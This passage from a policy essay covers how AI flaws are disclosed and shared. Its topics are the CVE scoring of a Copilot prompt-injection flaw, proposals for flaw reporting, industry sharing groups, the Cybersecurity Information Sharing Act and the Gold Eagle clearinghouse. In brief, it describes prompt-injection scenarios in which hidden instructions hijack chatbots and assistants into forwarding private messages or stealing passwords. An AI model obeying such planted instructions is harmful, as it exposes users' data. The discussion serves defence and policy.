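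The two scores for Copilot differ because Microsoft judged that the attack could spread beyond the flawed component and slightly damage integrity, while NIST judged that it could do neither. Either view is defensible, because an assistant designed to read a user's other files has no obvious boundary. The flaw's classification has also changed. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists it as "command injection", a narrower type than the general injection category in the current record.

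The Copilot record also includes ratings from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), using the kind of scheme that Spring and colleagues preferred to CVSS. CISA found no exploitation as of June 2025, but judged that attackers could automate the attack and that its technical impact was total. Security teams may find these separate judgments more useful than a choice between scores of 7.5 and 9.3.

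### Flaws that involve no attacker

In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) argue that the existing system needs substantial changes before it can cover the full range of AI problems. Cattell is from AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists, and Ghosh and Kaffee are from Hugging Face. Because many of the most harmful failures, such as a model that works badly for one ethnic group, don't fit the CVE program's definition of a vulnerability, they propose a broader category, the "flaw", meaning any unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope.

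Their argument is partly statistical. Everyone expects a spam filter to miss some messages, so a report of one missed email is of little use. Even thousands of such reports may only require updating the training data. A report is valuable if it describes an easy way to get past the filter. Claims of bias are harder to judge because the person reporting may have chosen unrepresentative examples, and the vendor may have the only data that could settle the question.

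Under their proposal, each vendor would publish a model card stating what a system is for, how well it should perform and which weaknesses the vendor does not plan to fix. Someone reporting a flaw would submit inputs and outputs that contradict the card, and software would check whether others could reproduce them. If the vendor rejected the report, the person could appeal to an independent panel, which could examine confidential data from the vendor. Accepted cases would stay on file so that the vendor could test later versions for the same problem. This would address a weakness of the Copilot record, which outsiders cannot use to check the fix.

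Because vendors write the cards, a company can reduce the number of flaws it has to answer for by promising little. Cattell and colleagues acknowledge that the card for one model from the French company Mistral was too sparse for their process. They would extend a card's scope to any use that becomes common, even if the vendor never intended it. That would help, but someone would have to decide how many users make a use common.

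Dempsey's work suggests a reply to the objection that CVE practice handles bias poorly. He and Grotto limited their argument to deliberate attacks, so the security system can leave bias to another process. They also mentioned that Twitter had offered rewards for finding bias in an algorithm, an idea borrowed from bug bounties. Musser and colleagues, including Dempsey, urged security researchers to consult people who work on bias, who had long studied how poor data and design choices lead to harm.

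This reply works for clear cases, but some failures belong to both fields. If a moderation model misses threats written in a particular dialect, its speakers get less protection, and anyone who wants to send threats can evade the model by writing in that dialect. Two separate processes could receive reports of the same defect and assign it to different teams. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a useful spam report that shows how to evade the filter, and Dempsey and Grotto's approach would also count that flaw as a security vulnerability. The disagreement is therefore mainly about failures that nobody has yet learned to exploit.

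### Where numbering stands now

The Copilot entry shows that the CVE program can accept a prompt injection flaw under an ordinary weakness type, even in a service that runs only on the vendor's servers. Cattell and colleagues had described entries for hosted services as rare. Microsoft is its own CNA, so it decides first whether a report about its assistant should get a CVE number. Cattell and colleagues noted that Microsoft's bug bounty excluded prompt injections unless they reached other users' privileged information. A company can reasonably set such a limit, but researchers elsewhere may then never see a record of the attacks it excludes.

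In May 2024 Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced the Secure Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have directed NIST and CISA to update the NVD and the CVE program to cover AI flaws. The bill was close to what Dempsey and Grotto had proposed, but it would also have created a separate database of AI incidents. It lapsed when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025.

A surge in new entries has also strained the system. By mid-November 2026 the year's total had passed 100,000, compared with about 18,000 in 2021. That was more than twice the total for 2025, as Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. Much of the increase comes from AI tools that find flaws in conventional software. The same staff must divide their time between those reports and flaws in AI systems, which take more specialised knowledge to assess.

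More than 700 people registered for a July 2026 forum on the increase. Notes from the CVE Program (2026) record complaints about duplicate reports, false positives and unsustainable workloads for staff. Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security objected to talk of catastrophe, arguing that CVE exists to name flaws and that a longer list does not by itself mean more danger. Other speakers described problems that also affect AI flaws, such as matching a flaw to the products it affects and finding someone responsible for an abandoned project. Participants supported more work on data standards but did not agree on how much the program should change.

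## Information sharing and the role of government agencies

A CVE record describes a flaw in a product but usually says much less about who is attacking it and how. Companies pass on that knowledge through information sharing, which is separate from disclosure. Suppose a bank notices that someone is planting hidden instructions in messages to its customer-service chatbot. Reporting the weakness to the chatbot's supplier would be disclosure, while telling other banks what wording the attacker used and which accounts sent it would be information sharing. The other banks could then look for similar messages or limit what their own chatbots can do, even if the supplier has no patch.

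### Why attacks on AI go unreported

Musser and colleagues concluded in 2023 that companies rarely told peers, suppliers, customers or government about the AI flaws they found or the attacks they saw. Many companies may also have missed attacks, because recognising an attack on a model can take machine-learning expertise, or at least familiarity with the signs, and many security teams have neither. Organisations also had no standard way of tracking their models and datasets, so nobody knew how common vulnerable systems were.

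Publicity also gave companies a strong reason to keep quiet about AI flaws, which several participants in the 2022 workshop thought attracted more attention than ordinary ones. Some organisations may even have preferred not to look for flaws in their AI systems.

Public collections of AI attacks were small. As of September 2022, MITRE's collection contained 15 cases, and only one, the corruption of Microsoft's Tay chatbot, resembled a real-world attack of a type researchers commonly study. The AI Incident Database, a catalogue of AI failures, tagged four incidents as deliberate. One was a clear case of data poisoning. The others were a blockchain security incident, a deepfake made to warn the public about deepfakes, and the 2010 "flash crash", in which someone manipulated trading algorithms.

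These counts are poor evidence of how often attacks happened. Musser and colleagues thought MITRE's collection was probably a severe undercount, because victims did not want the attention. But some workshop participants said that attackers had easier targets than AI, which would have kept the counts low even if every attack had been reported. The counts also predate ChatGPT, so they don't show how often today's assistants are attacked.

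### What makes a sharing group work

Dempsey and his co-authors recommended a trusted forum where companies could share information about incidents "on a protected basis". It could be a formal organisation or a regular meeting of people from the main companies. Workshop participants from industry and government said they would benefit from such exchanges, but that bureaucratic, policy and cultural barriers hindered them.

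Dempsey had already studied how these forums work in conventional security. In *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Governance Structures*, Sedenberg and Dempsey (2018) drew on interviews with 16 practitioners and experts to describe seven kinds of sharing arrangement, from government portals to secretive groups of individuals. They found that a company that shares information must trust that nobody will use it in a lawsuit, leak it to attackers or embarrass the company with it, and that recipients must trust that the information is accurate. Some groups also depend on reciprocity, with members expecting each other to contribute about as much as they receive.

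Sedenberg and Dempsey also found a trade-off between a group's size and its members' candour. In a 1998 directive, President Clinton envisaged one national information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for all industries, but separate industries set up their own, and there were more than 20 by the time of the study. The study's main example was the financial services ISAC, which benefited early on from personal relationships among security staff in New York. Banks also had a practical reason to help their competitors, because they traded with each other. By October 2017 the ISAC had 7,000 members, but eight of the largest US banks had already formed a smaller group.

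Other groups build trust through their rules. The Cyber Threat Alliance, which antivirus companies formed in 2014, requires every member to contribute information daily. Some small groups admit individuals only after existing members vouch for them, and may require those members to work for other employers.

A few large AI developers could probably run something like the Cyber Threat Alliance, because each sees many attacks and has information to trade. A hospital that uses one AI assistant has less to offer and may not recognise an attack. Sedenberg and Dempsey warned that closed groups of large companies may leave out smaller ones, though security vendors can pass on some of the information through their products. An AI forum would need a similar way to reach the many businesses that use models but do not build them.

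An AI information-sharing group would also need to decide what to share. Conventional groups mostly exchange "indicators of compromise", such as the name of a malicious file or the internet address of an attacker's server, which computers can check for automatically. But an attacker can reword a prompt injection, so a list of exact phrases may soon be out of date. An account of how the attack worked and which permissions it abused would stay useful for longer, but it takes more time to write and reveals more about the victim's systems. The 2018 study helps identify such problems, but it relies on a small set of interviews about conventional security and cannot show which design would work best for AI.

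### A forum for AI alone

A forum devoted to AI would conflict only slightly with Dempsey's objection to a separate policy area for AI if it only exchanged information. The financial ISAC serves one industry without creating a separate disclosure process for banks, and an AI group could do the same for AI companies. Sedenberg and Dempsey saw value in having many specialised groups, especially when people belonged to more than one and could carry general lessons between them.

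The conflict would arise if AI specialists joined the forum and other security staff did not. An attacker might plant instructions in a document, use them to hijack a company's AI assistant and then steal passwords from the company's network. The AI specialists might study only the hijacked assistant while the network team investigated only the stolen passwords. One solution would be to create AI subgroups inside the existing ISACs. The financial ISAC already had a couple of dozen subgroups in or around it in 2016. But a developer whose model is used in many industries might then have to join a subgroup in each industry's ISAC.

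The White House's July 2025 *AI Action Plan* recommended creating an AI-ISAC, led by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. It also recommended that agencies use existing channels to tell companies about known AI flaws. These recommendations are compatible with Dempsey's position as long as the AI-ISAC shares what it learns with the other ISACs.

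### Legal protection for companies that share

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 provides much of the legal protection that such a forum would need. It covers the sharing of "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures. According to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*, the Act limits companies' liability for sharing, exempts what they give the government from public-records requests, and ensures that sharing does not waive legal privileges. The Act also offers antitrust protection, which matters when competitors work together.

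The Act does not mention AI, but its definitions are broad. A cyber threat indicator includes information needed to describe a security vulnerability or a method of exploiting one. A security vulnerability is any attribute of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that could help someone defeat a security control. A hidden instruction that makes an email assistant forward private messages appears to fit these definitions, because it defeats the controls on who can read those messages.

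It is less clear whether the Act covers other AI flaws. A shirt pattern that hides its wearer from a camera probably counts only if the camera is there for security. The Act also excludes conduct that only breaches a consumer product's terms of service. A user who talks a chatbot into producing forbidden content may have done only that, so a company that shared the method could not be sure of protection. The Act probably covers many AI vulnerabilities, but a forum that wanted to discuss every kind of unwanted model behaviour would need contracts to protect discussions the Act doesn't cover.

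Companies argue that without legal protection they would share less information, and share it more slowly. On 1 November 2026, 35 business groups asked Congress to renew the Act for ten years, as Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. They pointed out that AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws so fast that defenders have little time to warn each other. The letter concerns attackers' use of AI, but the argument for protection may be even stronger for attacks on AI systems, because the evidence of an attack on a chatbot is often a conversation, and sharing it may expose a company to privacy claims.

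In the same example, the people in those conversations have an interest in keeping them private, and limiting liability makes it harder for them to sue a company that shares them. The Act requires companies to remove personal information that they know is not directly related to the threat. That is easy with an internet address, but harder with a long conversation that mixes the attack with the customer's details.

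Sedenberg and Dempsey also found no evidence that liability protection had increased sharing. Several of their interviewees said the Act had not changed how they viewed the risks. Companies still feared damage to their reputations and further attacks if their weaknesses became known. The Act was less than three years old when the paper appeared, and Sedenberg and Dempsey thought it might be too early to call it a failure. Their findings suggest that liability protection may be necessary for some companies but will not create a working forum by itself.

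The Act limits lawsuits against companies for sharing information, but customers can still sue over the breach itself. Dempsey can therefore support protected sharing while also wanting software makers to face more liability for insecure products.

The protection itself could lapse. The Act expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress later renewed it retroactively for one year in a law that President Trump signed on 3 February 2026, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, an article from the law firm Wiley Rein. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that a further stopgap runs until 11 December 2026. The House version of the annual defense bill includes a ten-year renewal, but the Senate version does not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, will not support a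 long renewal without provisions to stop what he regards as CISA's threats to free speech. Companies will find it hard to commit to a new forum while its legal basis could lapse within days.

### The recommendations and later policy

Dempsey also wanted agencies to apply their existing cybersecurity policies to AI explicitly. The most directly relevant policy is Binding Operational Directive 20-01, CISA's 2020 order that federal civilian agencies publish vulnerability disclosure policies. It defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness in an information system or its controls that a threat source could exploit. Dempsey and Grotto thought this definition already covered AI, but asked DHS, CISA's parent department, to say so clearly and to start working out what AI disclosure needed beyond ordinary disclosure.

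CISA has been inconsistent on this point. In January 2025 it published a playbook for sharing information about AI security with its industry partners. Information Security Media Group reported that the playbook mainly told organisations to report incidents and flaws in AI products through CISA's existing web pages. This is close to what Dempsey and Grotto wanted, although the playbook is guidance and does not amend the directive. But in July 2026 CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), with partners in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain, issued general advice on disclosure that does not mention AI. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) cites the 2020 directive without addressing whether it covers AI.

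Some of the new advice suits AI well. CISA accepts changes to settings and other mitigations as a response to a flaw, and warns that long delays before publication do not necessarily make users safer. But it also lists "repeatedly accessing the system" and copying data among activities a company may want to prohibit. AI researchers often have to send the same prompt many times to measure how often it causes a failure, and testing for model extraction takes many queries. A company that copied CISA's list into its policy without considering AI could ban the research it needs. This supports Dempsey and Grotto's case for naming AI.

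Executive Order 14306, which President Trump signed in June 2025, comes closest to Dempsey's general position. It directed the Defense Department, DHS and the Director of National Intelligence to bring AI software vulnerabilities into their agencies' existing vulnerability management processes by November 2025, and to share indicators of compromise for AI systems. However, the order does not by itself provide staff who can assess AI flaws.

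For software that the government buys, Dempsey and Grotto recommended that NIST's guidance on supply-chain security name AI vulnerabilities, because federal contracts would eventually require suppliers to follow that guidance. In July 2024, NIST published a supplement that extends its secure software development framework, including the part on responding to vulnerabilities, to generative AI models. This followed their recommendation to extend an existing standard, although less of the supplement may apply to suppliers of other kinds of AI.

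The other recommendation concerned the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a piece of software. When someone finds a flaw in a component, the operator can check the list to see whether a product contains that component. The federal government's 2021 description of what such a list should contain did not mention AI. Dempsey and Grotto wanted suppliers to list any pre-trained models they had built on, since a new product can inherit flaws from them. They added that users would need to know about the training data, which does not fit neatly into a list of software components.

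The two main industry formats for these lists have since added ways to record models and datasets, CycloneDX in 2023 and SPDX in 2024. Suppliers can therefore list their models in a form that other companies' tools can read. The formats do not require anyone to provide the information, so buyers would have to demand it in their contracts.

Musser and colleagues recommended in 2023 that agencies explain how their existing cybersecurity rules apply to AI and set minimum security standards. They did not call for a new AI security statute, because participants thought the law was still too unsettled for them to judge whether it needed major changes. There was reason to doubt that agencies would respond, since many had declined to answer or given superficial answers when a 2019 executive order required them to document their authority over AI.

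Dempsey pointed out that several regulators, including New York's Department of Financial Services, had already explained how anti-discrimination rules apply to AI, and he wanted them to do the same for security. In October 2024, the New York regulator explained how its existing cybersecurity rules covered risks from AI and added no new requirements. At the federal level, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* describes an administration that is governing AI mainly through cybersecurity, procurement and similar policies instead of a separate regulatory regime. These developments fit Dempsey's proposals, but others had made similar arguments, and he may not have influenced either development.

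### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

The government's largest recent project in this area is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the administration announced on 14 July 2026. President Trump had ordered it six weeks earlier in Executive Order 14409. The Treasury hosts it, with support from CISA and the Pentagon. AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure can take part voluntarily. The White House (2026) says Gold Eagle uses existing government authorities and resources.

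Gold Eagle deals with the many flaws that AI tools are finding in conventional software. Staff check that reported flaws are real, remove duplicates and try to stop organisations from repeating each other's scans. Engineers from industry and government then decide which flaws are most urgent and work on fixes. An official quoted in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* said the administrators were still building a way to distribute the information without leaks.

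Descriptions of Gold Eagle do not make entirely clear whether it also covers flaws in AI models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* refers to "AI-related vulnerabilities and threats", which could include them. But *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*, from the law firm Steptoe, describes the order's aims as scanning for software vulnerabilities, validating them and distributing patches. Gold Eagle would suit an ordinary bug in the program that runs a model, especially if an AI tool had found it. It is poorly suited to a prompt injection that has no patch, and the official descriptions do not explain what staff would do with one.

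A researcher who finds a flaw in an AI model can still report it through existing disclosure channels. Wiley Rein notes in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) that Gold Eagle does not replace existing disclosure programs, and that CISA wants people to keep using VINCE, its established platform for coordinating disclosure, for traditional reports. Gold Eagle works within VINCE. If it reduces the time staff spend on duplicate reports, they may have more time for unusual AI flaws, but a large enough volume of new reports could leave them with less.

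Gold Eagle also faces the trust problems that Sedenberg and Dempsey described. They thought the federal government could not realistically become the central hub for cybersecurity information, partly because companies did not trust it enough. Several interviewees were reluctant to share with any US agency after Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about NSA surveillance, and the NSA's director is among the officials responsible for the clearinghouse. Gold Eagle has a narrower purpose than the hub they had in mind, and companies may be more willing to share a flaw in widely used software than details of an attack on themselves. But a senior official told reporters that the project would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress let the 2015 Act lapse. Wiley Rein advises companies to check whether the Act covers what they plan to share through Gold Eagle and, if it does not, to look for protection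 in the terms of participation.
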